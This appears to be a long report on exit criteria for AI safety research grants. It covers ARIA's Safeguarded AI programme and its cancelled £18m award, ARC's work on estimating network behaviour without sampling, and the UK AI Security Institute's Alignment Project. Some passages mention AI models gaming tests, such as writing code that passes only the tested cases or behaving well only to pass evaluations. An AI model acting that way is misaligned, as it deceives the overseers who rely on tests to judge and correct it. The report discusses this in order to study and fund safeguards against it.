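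These are unusually good terms for a theory grant. The comparison with earlier work discourages easy milestones, because a team that sets itself a trivial problem will struggle to explain why nobody has solved it. But the time limit covers only a positive answer, while a proof in either direction would satisfy the terms of the invented logical induction grant.

Teams could change the problems they worked on, and Dalrymple expected that a team might reasonably do so every quarter or even every month. If a problem turned out to be badly posed or too hard, the team had to discuss a new one with him, and probably with the other theorists. This flexibility suits mathematics, where finding the right question is often most of the work. But a team could also switch problems shortly before each deadline and never miss one. ARIA could have prevented this by letting teams change problems freely while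 keeping the date by which they had to solve something.

ARIA planned to add a confidential survey of everyone in the programme, twice a year, to find out whether other theorists were using a team's results, whether the team was using theirs, and how well it collaborated. ARIA would also consider whether the work excited anyone outside the programme. It described these measures as attempts to approximate each team's "Shapley Value".

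The Shapley value is a way of dividing credit for a joint result. If teams join a project one at a time, a team's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when it arrives, taken over every possible order of arrival. Suppose the language is worth £6 million if it has team A's core definitions and at least one method of checking proofs, which either team B or team C can supply, and nothing otherwise. A's arrival raises the value from zero to £6 million in four of the six possible orders, B's in one and C's in one, so A's Shapley value is £4 million and B and C have £1 million each.

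This is better than asking what ARIA would lose by dropping each team alone. B and C could do the same job, so ARIA would lose nothing by dropping only one of them. A funder who reasoned this way about each team would drop both and lose the whole £6 million.

A survey can only approximate the calculation. The theorists were also competing for the next round of funding, so a team could gain by marking its rivals down or trading praise with friends. ARIA would get more reliable answers by asking each team to name another team's definition or theorem that its own proofs depend on, because a reader could check this in the papers.

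Peer use is also poor evidence of relevance. Twenty teams could build on one another's definitions for years and produce a language that no power engineer can use. ARIA expected better measures once the applications teams supplied simplified test problems. It could then count how many of those problems a method handled, or measure how concisely the language expressed them. ARIA called these measures speculative, but unlike a survey of theorists, they would have detected a language that was unusable in practice.

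### Which theory projects continued

The first theory grants were to run until September 2025, and ARIA planned to decide in March 2025 which teams would continue for another year. If the teams signed on schedule in September 2024, they had only about six months to work before the decision, followed by a generous six months of funded notice. With the numbers from the stopping example, half a year without a breakthrough lowers the chance that an agenda is sound only from 20% to 18%. ARIA therefore had to rely almost entirely on smaller results, the survey and its director's judgment.

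It had also estimated the second-year budget at £1.9 million, a little over half of the first year's maximum of £3.5 million. If it had spent that maximum, it could not have renewed every project at the same size, even if all of them had met their criteria. Existing teams had to apply again, alongside newcomers. A shrinking budget forces a funder to choose, which prevents the drift that general support can allow. But each team then has to compete with the others, and can't tell from its own milestones whether its funding will continue.

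A list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now marks 15 of 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed:

| Closed project | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Safety: Core representation underlying safeguarded AI | Ohad Kammar, University of Edinburgh |
| Axiomatic Theories of String Diagrams for Categories of Probabilistic Processes | Fabio Zanasi, University College London |
| Learning-Theoretic AI Safety | Vanessa Kosoy, Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience |
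| Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes | Nobuko Yoshida, University of Oxford |
| True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems Total | Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, Glasgow Lab for AI Verification |
| Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems | Alexandra Silva, University College London and Cornell University |
| Hyper-optimised Tensor Contraction for Neural Networks Verification | Stefano Gogioso, Hashberg Ltd |

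In one active project, David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK is working on a general theory of how systems fit together. In another, Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham is working on certificates showing that a system with random behaviour meets its specification over time.

Seven of the 22 projects closed, which is about a third and towards the low end of the 30 to 50% that ARIA warns may change direction sharply or close. ARIA does not say why each one closed. A team may have solved its problem, lost the competition for money, or not wanted to continue. Yoshida also co-led one of the nine applications projects, so the end of a theory project did not necessarily mean that ARIA had lost confidence in its leader.

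Of the closed projects, Kosoy's was the closest to agent foundations. A funder considering a grant for similar work would learn a lot from knowing whether ARIA ended the project because its mathematics failed, because the other teams had no use for it, or for some unrelated reason. ARIA could make this clear by publishing one sentence explaining each closure.

### An award before its milestones

The machine-learning area, TA2 in the original numbering, was to build the AI parts of the gatekeeper. These parts would help experts turn their knowledge into formal models, reason efficiently about those models, check whether a plan was safe, and train controllers with reliable backups. ARIA intended to give all this work to one organisation.

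ARIA divided the funding into two phases. The first, which opened in April 2025, offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with one or two people working on a full proposal for three and a half months. ARIA explained in its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), that this would give more teams time to prepare and reduce the risk of the large award. It also warned that it "may choose to fund zero teams" in the second phase if it was not confident enough in any of them.

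The second phase was a single award of £18 million, about 31% of the programme's budget, for work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA opened applications on 25 June 2025 with a deadline of 1 October, and teams without first-phase funding could also apply. Under the second call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), applicants would propose technical milestones, then refine and settle them with ARIA at the start of the project. No milestones could therefore be binding until ARIA had chosen a winner.

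ARIA also asked applicants to write 30 to 50 pages, including up to 10 on the technical questions and up to 40 on how the organisation would run. It would accept only a non-profit based in Britain, with excellent computer security and a board committed to the public interest, because the methods could be dangerous if misused. Applicants needed at least £3.6 million in pledges from other funders, conditional on winning, and preferably letters from people who would join the staff if they won.

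ARIA could have based an exit criterion on two of its technical questions. It asked applicants to propose a measure for each of the four technical objectives and to record how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on it. It then asked how the results would change over two years, given both the team's work and general improvements in AI. ARIA evidently knew that outside progress might affect the value of the award, but it did not say how much progress would make it withdraw.

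### How ARIA cancelled the award

Dalrymple explained the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He said that every leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected at that point. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, showed the same trend across the last four or five models. He now expected that many of the capabilities needed for the gatekeeper would appear soon without ARIA's help, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

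Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that they would probably choose no winner. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said this had not occurred to him so close to the end of the application period, but that he quickly agreed once he saw it was possible. ARIA's chief executive approved the decision in a call.

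Dalrymple gave no date for these conversations. If ARIA kept to its 1 October deadline, they probably took place around the end of September, about two months before the interview. By then, serious applicants would have written most of their proposals.

Suppose, for example, that the capabilities would be worth £20 million a year to their users, and that the winning team would deliver them at the end of 2027. If AI companies would otherwise supply them at the end of 2030, the award buys three years of benefits, worth £60 million. If companies would supply them in the middle of 2028, it buys only six months, worth £10 million, and ARIA should not spend £18 million on it. The award breaks even if the team would be about 11 months ahead of the companies.

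On this view, ARIA had no reason to think worse of the idea or the applicants. The award would be a poor use of money even if the agenda was sound and the team excellent. In the stopping example, by contrast, a foundation gives up because silence makes it doubt that an agenda is sound. MIRI's leaders had also acted on forecasts of AI progress, but they feared that AI would arrive before the mathematics was ready, whereas Dalrymple expected AI to do much of the planned work.

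Dalrymple's November argument covers only part of the award. Better models from AI companies could help write proofs, but they would not create a secure non-profit organisation with a public-spirited board, which most of each application was about. ARIA could reply that the organisation was mainly meant to keep powerful new methods under control, and that this would achieve little if companies were already selling similar ones. That is plausible, but it is a different argument from Dalrymple's.

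### The redesigned programme

After cancelling the award, ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would also drop the planned second phase for applications in cyber-physical systems such as power grids. The existing teams would finish their projects, and a few might receive extensions for exceptional progress. One existing team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA had planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and help them build full products. Most teams had therefore always expected to stop then, but now even a team that had met all its goals could not compete for the second-phase funding.

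ARIA said it had wanted to show companies a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It said rapid progress had falsified its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a clear reason to stop, and an outsider can check it by looking at what companies now sell. But the hypothesis was not among the three claims the programme had set out to test, and the teams did not learn that their next grant depended on it until ARIA announced that it was false.

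Dalrymple then became a technical adviser to the programme, which ARIA described as his decision, and Ammann succeeded him as Programme Director. She had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began and had taken part in the conversation that led to the cancellation. DARPA's speech researchers had lost their follow-on under a director who wanted something different from what the person who hired them had wanted. ARIA avoided a similar break by choosing a successor who already knew the plan, and it left the TA1 contracts, funding and objectives unchanged. However, Ammann is less likely to question decisions she helped to make.

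Ammann published a new thesis for the programme in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA had moved the £18 million into TA1, now called Tooling, to make the tools more ambitious and finish them sooner. TA2 now means Applications, with an initial focus on cybersecurity. Her second reason for the redesign was that an international agreement to use AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

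According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple told the Guardian while he was still director that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the harm. Software that resists attack fits that aim and can produce results quickly, whereas a power company may take years to trust a new controller.

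The AI progress that undermined the old plan helps the new one. A proof checker can accept work from any AI system, so the tools become more useful as models improve. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their models on ARIA's open-source examples. A model can sometimes cheat on tests by writing code that works only for the tested cases, but this is much harder if it must also supply a proof.

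Some of the old milestones no longer made sense. The machine-learning organisation was due to approve the software's requirements in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code in August or September 2027. Without it, ARIA needed someone else to do both. Ammann lists long-term maintenance of the tools as an open question for the programme. The theorists were due to deliver the full definition of their language in September 2026. Her thesis still lists such a definition as an aim but gives it no separate date. A funder that cancels one part of a programme should check which other milestones depended on it and set new ones at the same time.

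The first cybersecurity call ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each Blue Team, which builds secure software, and £2 million to £3 million for a Red Team to attack it. ARIA then opened a rolling competition for more Blue Teams, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK's *ARIA* notice for that round. ARIA's *funding opportunities* page lists £20 million for the whole call, with three to six Blue Teams. ARIA has not yet named the winners of the first round.

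Under the rolling terms on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Blue Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and the Red Team will attack each verified system. This follows the pattern of HACMS, whose founding manager, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive, but her phases lasted 18 months. A team that starts in January 2027 could complete six cycles by the end of the programme, so ARIA can see failures early enough to act on them. ARIA also now tells applicants that it reserves the right to make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early.

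### Did discretion save £18 million?

ARIA's supporters can make a strong case for how it handled the award. A director who understood the field noticed that the plan was out of date, told his colleagues, and ended it within a few conversations, even though he had designed it himself. A funder with more formal procedures might have finished the competition, felt obliged to choose a winner, and spent two years paying for work that AI companies were doing anyway.

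Fixed milestones might even have made this harder to see. Suppose ARIA had made the award and measured the winner by the share of 200 safety specifications its system could prove. Off-the-shelf tools prove 20% at the start, and the milestone is 60%. After 18 months the team's system proves 65%, which meets the milestone. But the team built it on the latest commercial models, which now prove 62% on their own, so ARIA's £18 million has bought an improvement of only three percentage points.

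The baseline that ARIA asked applicants to measure when they applied would not have exposed this problem. ARIA would have needed to retest the best available tools at every review and judge the team by the difference between its results and theirs. Ordinary engineering programmes have the same weakness when a competitor's product improves quickly, but it matters especially here because the same companies supply both the team's tools and the competition.

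Still, the case is weaker evidence for discretion over fixed milestones than it first appears, because ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner, which even a funder with the strictest milestones can do. ARIA did not have to dismiss staff, break a contract or disappoint a team that its director had worked with for a year. It is harder to tell whether ARIA can end a running project for good reasons. The seven closed theory projects would be better evidence on that if ARIA had explained the closures.

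ARIA moved the £18 million to other work rather than saving it, so the gain is the difference between what the money will achieve when spent on tools and what it would have achieved at the machine-learning organisation. That difference may be large, but the extra money for tools may also do less good than a second team working on machine learning would have done. The original plan would have tested that team against benchmarks from the applications teams. If much of the new money goes to theory, where ARIA relies on peer use and subjective review, it will be harder to tell whether the move was wise.

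Keeping the money in the programme probably made it easier to cancel the award. Dalrymple could admit that one part was no longer needed without losing a third of his budget. General support may have helped MIRI's leaders in the same way when they gave up their 2017 research. A funder that wants its managers to report bad news could promise to let them propose another use for whatever they save, and have someone else decide whether the new use is good enough.

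### The trigger ARIA did not write down

Even if the decision was right, a critic can object to how ARIA made it. Dalrymple said that AI had progressed faster than he expected, but ARIA had not published a forecast to check this against. Almost any rate of progress could have supported a change to the award. If AI had improved slowly, ARIA might have cancelled it because no team could succeed by 2027. Faster progress could instead have justified a larger award, since reliable safeguards had become more urgent.

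A written trigger might have helped ARIA too. When ARIA opened the main competition in June 2025, about seven of the twelve months Dalrymple later cited had already passed. If he had written down in April what he expected models to be able to do by midsummer, he could have compared that forecast with the results before inviting teams to spend the summer on proposals. He might still have opened the competition, but he would have had to consider whether to go ahead.

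How much applicants lost depended on how they had funded the work. ARIA gave the first-phase teams up to £1 million between them, which largely covered them. Applicants without this funding had no such protection, and may also have used up goodwill with donors and potential recruits. ARIA had warned that it might not choose a winner, but only if it lacked confidence in the teams, so a good team could reasonably have concluded that it was safe. Dalrymple did not discuss these losses in the interview.

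Cancelling an award raises a question of fairness and may also discourage teams from entering later competitions. Suppose a proposal takes £60,000 of unpaid work, and winning would be worth £1 million to a team that has a one in ten chance. The expected gain is £100,000, so the team should apply. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that ARIA will cancel for reasons unrelated to the proposals, the expected gain falls to £50,000, which is less than the cost of the work, so it should not apply. The strongest teams may be the first to stop applying because they have other ways to raise money.

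ARIA could have reduced this cost at little expense. Paying ten serious applicants £20,000 each after a cancellation would have come to £200,000, about 1% of the award. ARIA could also have asked for a five-page technical plan first and requested the long governance section only from teams it still wanted to fund.

Reading the proposals before cancelling might also have been useful. ARIA had asked teams to predict how much they would add to ordinary AI progress, which was what it needed to know, and after a short wait it could have compared several informed answers. But anyone competing for £18 million has a reason to predict a large contribution, so those answers might not have changed the decision. Forecasts from researchers who were not applying would have been more useful, and ARIA could have commissioned them in the spring.

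### Turning outside progress into an exit criterion

A funder can set a condition for cancelling an award because of outside progress and still keep its discretion. In April 2025 ARIA could have taken 50 modelling and proof problems from its applications teams, kept them private and tested the best commercial models on them. It could then have announced that it would cancel the award if any model solved at least 30 by 1 September. Applicants would have known the risk, and readers could have checked the decision. ARIA could still have cancelled for another reason, provided that it explained why the original test didn't cover that reason.

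The choice of problems matters because progress in one skill does not guarantee progress in the others. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs as evidence that AI can now do long programming jobs. The work would have taken a person two to 17 weeks. This supports Dalrymple's expectation that AI companies would supply useful coding ability. It is weaker evidence on whether their models can train a grid controller with a proven safety bound, which the cancelled award was also meant to achieve. ARIA could test ordinary models on all four of the original objectives at the end of 2027. If the models still fail at two, Dalrymple was at least partly wrong about what they would achieve by default.

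The same question arises for a grant that pays only for mathematics. In the invented logical induction grant, if an AI system became able to prove the team's listed lemmas in a week for a few thousand pounds, the foundation should stop paying mathematicians to prove them, even if the team were on schedule. It might still pay the same people to choose better definitions and to judge whether the theorems say anything useful about real AI systems. To check for this before each payment, the foundation could give the best available system the next lemma on the list, with a fixed budget and the same background papers the team has. If the system produced a correct proof, the foundation and the team would have a month to agree on work that the system could not yet do. If they did not agree, the foundation would withhold the remaining money.

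## Testable targets in recent alignment theory: ARC and the Alignment Project

A theory team can promise a proof or disproof of a stated claim, a method that beats a stated baseline, or a result that other researchers use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI alignment theory, has recently published work of all three kinds. Its executive director, Paul Christiano, was the adviser most optimistic about MIRI in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review. Britain's AI Security Institute began funding alignment research on a larger scale in 2025, and pays grantees monthly based on their milestone reports.

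### Predicting a network without sampling it

Developers usually estimate how often an AI system misbehaves by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. This works badly for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example in which a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If a developer can tell from the system's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in all, and multiply the results to get one in 10^18. Counting catastrophes instead would take about 10^18 samples.

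ARC wants algorithms that exploit structure like this in any neural network. It calls their estimates mechanistic, because they are based on the network's weights and never on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, someone relying on sampling would estimate that it outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. If a mechanistic method has found no structural reason to expect this, it counts those 100 outputs but keeps the same estimate for the other inputs. The explanation it uses may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only a program has to read it. ARC hopes eventually to estimate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, even if the model behaves well in every test, and then to train the model to reduce that chance.

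In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around what it calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose somebody runs a network 10,000 times to estimate its average output. According to the principle, a mechanistic method given a suitable explanation, about as long as the network's description, could do at least as well with the same amount of computing. This should hold for any network and any computing budget. The method must also answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer. ARC admits that it previously had no particular benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough.

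### A conjecture that is hard to settle

*A computational no-coincidence principle*, an early 2025 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns a version of an older belief into a precise conjecture. The belief, which ARC takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, is that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never turn two different strings of bits into the same string. In a circuit on 30 bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 should. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have this property for an obvious reason.

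ARC conjectures that a fast checking program could recognise such reasons when given a circuit and a fairly short hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint would make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits no hint would do so. ARC writes that it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and "pivot to a new research direction" if the conjecture is false.

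This resembles an exit criterion, but it may never apply. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A disproof would also be very hard. The conjecture is a weaker form of the open claim that NP = coNP, so a disproof would almost certainly show that NP ≠ coNP. That would settle the P versus NP problem, which has been open for half a century. A foundation that required a proof or disproof within three years would almost certainly end the grant and learn very little about the agenda.

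A funder could instead accept a disproof that relies on an assumption most cryptographers believe. It would also need to decide whether a given failure counts against the idea or only against its wording. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property. But ARC also says it is not committed to this formulation, so it might reasonably adopt another.

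### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC has proved a narrower theorem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each total. The researchers chose the weights at random, did not train the networks, and tried to estimate each network's average output over random inputs.

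The method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order statistics, called cumulants, which measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. It tracks more of these when it is allowed more computing.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the method needs less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers layers that apply polynomial functions. In experiments with a more common function, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

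Publishing this proof would have been a low-risk milestone, because ARC had already written in 2025 that it believed it had the algorithm and was expanding a sketch into a full proof. A funder that made publication the test at that point would have learned mainly whether the sketch was sound and whether the team could finish. This is useful to know, but it is weak evidence about whether ARC can explain a trained network.

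The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture an error bound that grows eightfold when the depth doubles, if the method tracks cumulants up to the third order. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to do better on networks with eight hidden layers, with at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best one to avoid it. If many capable teams enter and sampling keeps winning, ARC should be less confident in its approach. ARC also warned that entrants could cheat the program that counts their operations, so a funder that pays for a good score should have someone read the winning code.

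### A network with 432 parameters

Trained networks are harder than random ones, because training builds structure into the weights that a random network would almost never have. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (adjustable numbers), while commercial language models have billions. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

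| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC had achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full explanation, much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched sampling, with a more or less full explanation |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial explanation that does not yet give a competitive estimate |

ARC challenges other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, with an average squared error no larger than sampling would have with the same amount of computation. For example, testing the network on 10,000 random lists typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy, so a mechanistic method with the same budget has to do at least as well. One close estimate could be luck, so ARC suggests altering the weights at random and testing the method on many altered copies.

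ARC's partial explanation of this network covers five of its 16 neurons. One of them roughly stores the largest positive number seen up to the step before last. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC also hand-built a larger network that does the same task with 99% accuracy. So ARC knows a good way to find the second-largest number, but still can't explain how well the trained network does it.

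The challenge was still open in summer 2026. In a discussion of his *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. One commenter claimed to have done it with a private program whose result matched a sampled estimate to six decimal places. Sampling would need roughly 180 billion lists to be that precise, so the match suggests that the two figures were not independent and doesn't prove the claim. ARC's test on altered copies would settle whether the claim is true.

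In early experiments on rare outputs of language models, a method inspired by ARC's theory did worse than the baseline, though *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, notes that methods using a model's internals still beat naive sampling. ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights. A sceptic could say that ARC replaced a test it had failed with an easier one. ARC says it needs to understand random networks first and can then adapt its methods to each step of training. Both may be right, so a funder that agrees to an easier problem should set a date for returning to the harder one.

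ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so ARC and its funder might also disagree about whether a method that did some sampling could count as passing the 432-parameter test. The funder could name a judge in advance, or drop the word and accept any method that beats the best available sampling method.

### When other researchers use a result

Researchers outside ARC have begun to build on its no-coincidence conjecture. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over a standard normal distribution. They proposed such networks as a setting for the conjecture, which would bring it closer to the systems ARC wants to explain. *Amplifying the Computational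 No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a forum post from March 2025, proves that with one more plausible assumption, the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself.

Use of this kind is good evidence that other people can understand an idea and find it interesting, but not that the idea is true. Neither work tests whether ARC can explain a trained network. ARIA faced a similar limit when it judged its Safeguarded AI theorists partly by how much they used one another's work. A foundation could strengthen the evidence by counting only researchers it does not fund and by asking whether their proofs would fail without the team's definition. It would also need to be patient, because even a quick response to a new idea may take most of a year to appear.

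### What a former researcher doubted

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plan. ARC supported him in writing posts about the obstacles and told readers about the posts on its blog.

He worried most about facts that a model has simply learned. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama", and the only explanation is that the words often appeared together in its training data. ARC would have to accept many such facts without further explanation. But a program looking for explanations might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a learned fact, and so miss a model that behaves well only to pass its tests. If the program instead tried to explain too much, it could waste its budget. For example, it might spend its time rediscovering gravity because the model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits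 the Earth but hasn't connected the two.

Matolcsi did not see how ARC would distinguish brute facts from facts that have an explanation, and he noticed that his colleagues often put off other hard questions until they had solved this one. The problem matters to a funder too, because a team can never miss a milestone if it can classify anything it fails to explain as a brute fact.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer allows itself this way out. In a self-contained system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent, ARC now expects to explain everything, including how much losing a queen reduces the program's chance of winning. ARC takes only facts about the outside world as given, and would learn them separately, preferring simple facts to complicated ones. He accepted that this makes the agenda more ambitious, but it also makes failure easier to recognise.

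The reply is less complete for real data. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher writing for himself says that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world inputs, although the questions have become more definite. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, but he says nobody has yet turned that hope into a precise conjecture. ARC could therefore pass the AlgZoo test without testing two large parts of its plan.

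### When would ARC stop?

ARC says on its website that it expects to keep working on similar problems until it becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to take on other areas. It does not say there what would make it more pessimistic, set a date or mention any condition from a funder.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He calls the agenda a "falsifiable technical bet", and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to 12 months. He also says that ARC is prepared to give up any method that does not scale as well as training does. According to the insider's account, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn a network's learned structure into a better estimate, and continued failure would be "a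 huge red flag".

These statements are much more useful to a funder than the one on the website, but they do not commit ARC to stopping. A funder could turn them into an exit criterion by choosing a test and a date. Suppose the funder gives ARC until August 2027 to pass the 432-parameter test, and guesses that ARC has a 60% chance of passing if its agenda will eventually work and a 15% chance if it will not. A pass would then raise the chance that the agenda will work from Christiano's 10% to 31%, and a failure would lower it to 5%.

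Whether 5% is too low depends on how much the funder values success. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. A funder who accepts that estimate might keep paying even at 5%, and would then need a harder or more informative test to decide whether to stop.

### The Alignment Project's terms

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has to make such decisions for many teams at once. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (July 2025) described a global fund of more than £15 million. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports grants of £50,000 to £1 million to projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, and other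 backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian government's AI safety institute.

The fund pays for experiments as well as theory. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists learning theory and guarantees in reinforcement learning among the research areas, alongside interpretability and cognitive science. A reinforcement learning team might try to prove that a system trained with rewards will rarely break a rule in situations that were not in its training. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that AISI also offers access to computing and mentoring from its own scientists, who could notice problems missing from a written report.

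According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute holds a kick-off meeting with each team, ideally within two weeks of signing the funding agreement. It then pays monthly in arrears, "subject to submission of milestone-based reporting". In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance.

These payment terms require a team to submit a report, but not to have met the milestone. This suits theory well, because a mathematician who writes "we tried this lemma and it is false" has still met the requirement. But the terms do not cover renewal, termination, or what happens after several bad reports. Each project's funding agreement may cover these. If it does not, AISI gets regular information and has little money at risk between payments, but has no commitment to act on what it learns.

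Monthly payment also affects what teams promise. A team trying to beat a baseline can report a new score every month, and one working on a proof can describe its latest attempt. But other researchers may not use a new definition until after the grant has ended. If AISI looked only at monthly progress, it would tend to favour measurable methods over definitions that other people might later need. It could avoid this by asking for a written account each month and judging the work only once or twice a year.

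With more than 60 projects, AISI can also learn how well its teams forecast their own progress, which a funder of one institute cannot. It could ask each team to name three milestones at the start and estimate the probability of meeting each. Suppose the teams set 180 milestones and give each a 70% chance. AISI can trust similar forecasts in the next round if the teams meet 126, but should discount them if the teams meet only 80. This would help AISI judge whether a team that has missed a milestone is in unusual trouble or was simply as optimistic as the others, though it would not show which agendas will make AI safer.

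## What the cases share, where they differ, and a draft set of criteria

Nobody yet knows what the AI Security Institute will do when one of its 60 or so alignment teams stops making progress. In most of the older cases, funders have already made a decision of that kind. In the table, "real review" means a review that could have ended the funding.

| Case | Promise made in advance | Who judged | Time to first real review | Why the work continued or stopped | What happened to the people |
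|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI | Three renewal conditions, any one of which was enough | The funder's staff and advisers, later a committee | About a year | One enthusiastic outside review led to renewal; support later lapsed | MIRI had reserves and other donors |
| MIRI's 2017 research directions | Hiring goals, but no public research goals | MIRI's leaders | Nearly four years, as far as outsiders know | The leaders lost hope, partly because progress was slow and AGI might be near | Some left, others changed topic |
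| MIRI's agent foundations team | No public goals with dates | MIRI's leaders | No public schedule | The leaders thought AI was advancing too fast for the work to pay off | The team left, and some members struggled to find money |
| HHMI investigators | A long first term with a lenient review | Outside panels, then HHMI's leaders | Five years, now seven | The panel's view of an investigator's best work | Two more years of funding |
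| ARPA-E projects | Technical milestones, some of them go/no-go | The programme manager | Three months | ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 early, nearly all with red ratings | Unknown |
| DARPA's speech programme | About 1,000 words with under 10% error | DARPA | Five years, at the final test | Harpy met the target, but DARPA declined a follow-on | Carnegie Mellon built another speech system in the 1980s |
| DARPA's HACMS | Vehicles that resist hackers | A paid Red Team | 18 months | The main attacks failed, and DARPA used the methods elsewhere | The founding manager now runs ARIA |
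| ARIA's theory projects | Success criteria that each team proposed | The Programme Director, helped by a survey of peers | About six months | 7 of 22 closed, for reasons ARIA has not published | About six months of funded notice |
| ARIA's £18m award | A winner, if any team was good enough | The Programme Director and senior colleagues | Before the award | The director expected AI companies to do much of the work | Some applicants had written long proposals unpaid |
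| ARC | A test on a 432-parameter network, with no deadline | ARC | None fixed | Still running | Still at work |
| The Alignment Project | Milestones, with monthly reports | The AI Security Institute | Unknown | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

### How often a missed milestone ended the work

The table contains five large decisions to stop or not to continue, and none followed from a missed milestone. Open Philanthropy's support lapsed without a public explanation. MIRI's leaders changed their minds about the 2017 directions, and later about whether agent foundations could produce results in time. DARPA turned down a follow-on to a programme that had met its target. ARIA cancelled its award before any team could have missed a milestone.

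MIRI has changed course in this way for most of its history. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making AI safe. MIRI lists further changes of focus in about 2006, 2013, 2017 and 2023, and does not attribute any of them to a missed target. It says the last change was partly a response to the release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some of its staff more than they had expected.

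These cases don't prove that milestones are useless. MIRI's two programmes and ARIA's award had no public, dated research milestones to miss. ARPA-E did set milestones, and nearly every project that ended early had missed a major one, although most teams that missed one kept their funding. The five large decisions are also an unusual sample, because funders seldom give interviews about teams they quietly dropped for missing a target.

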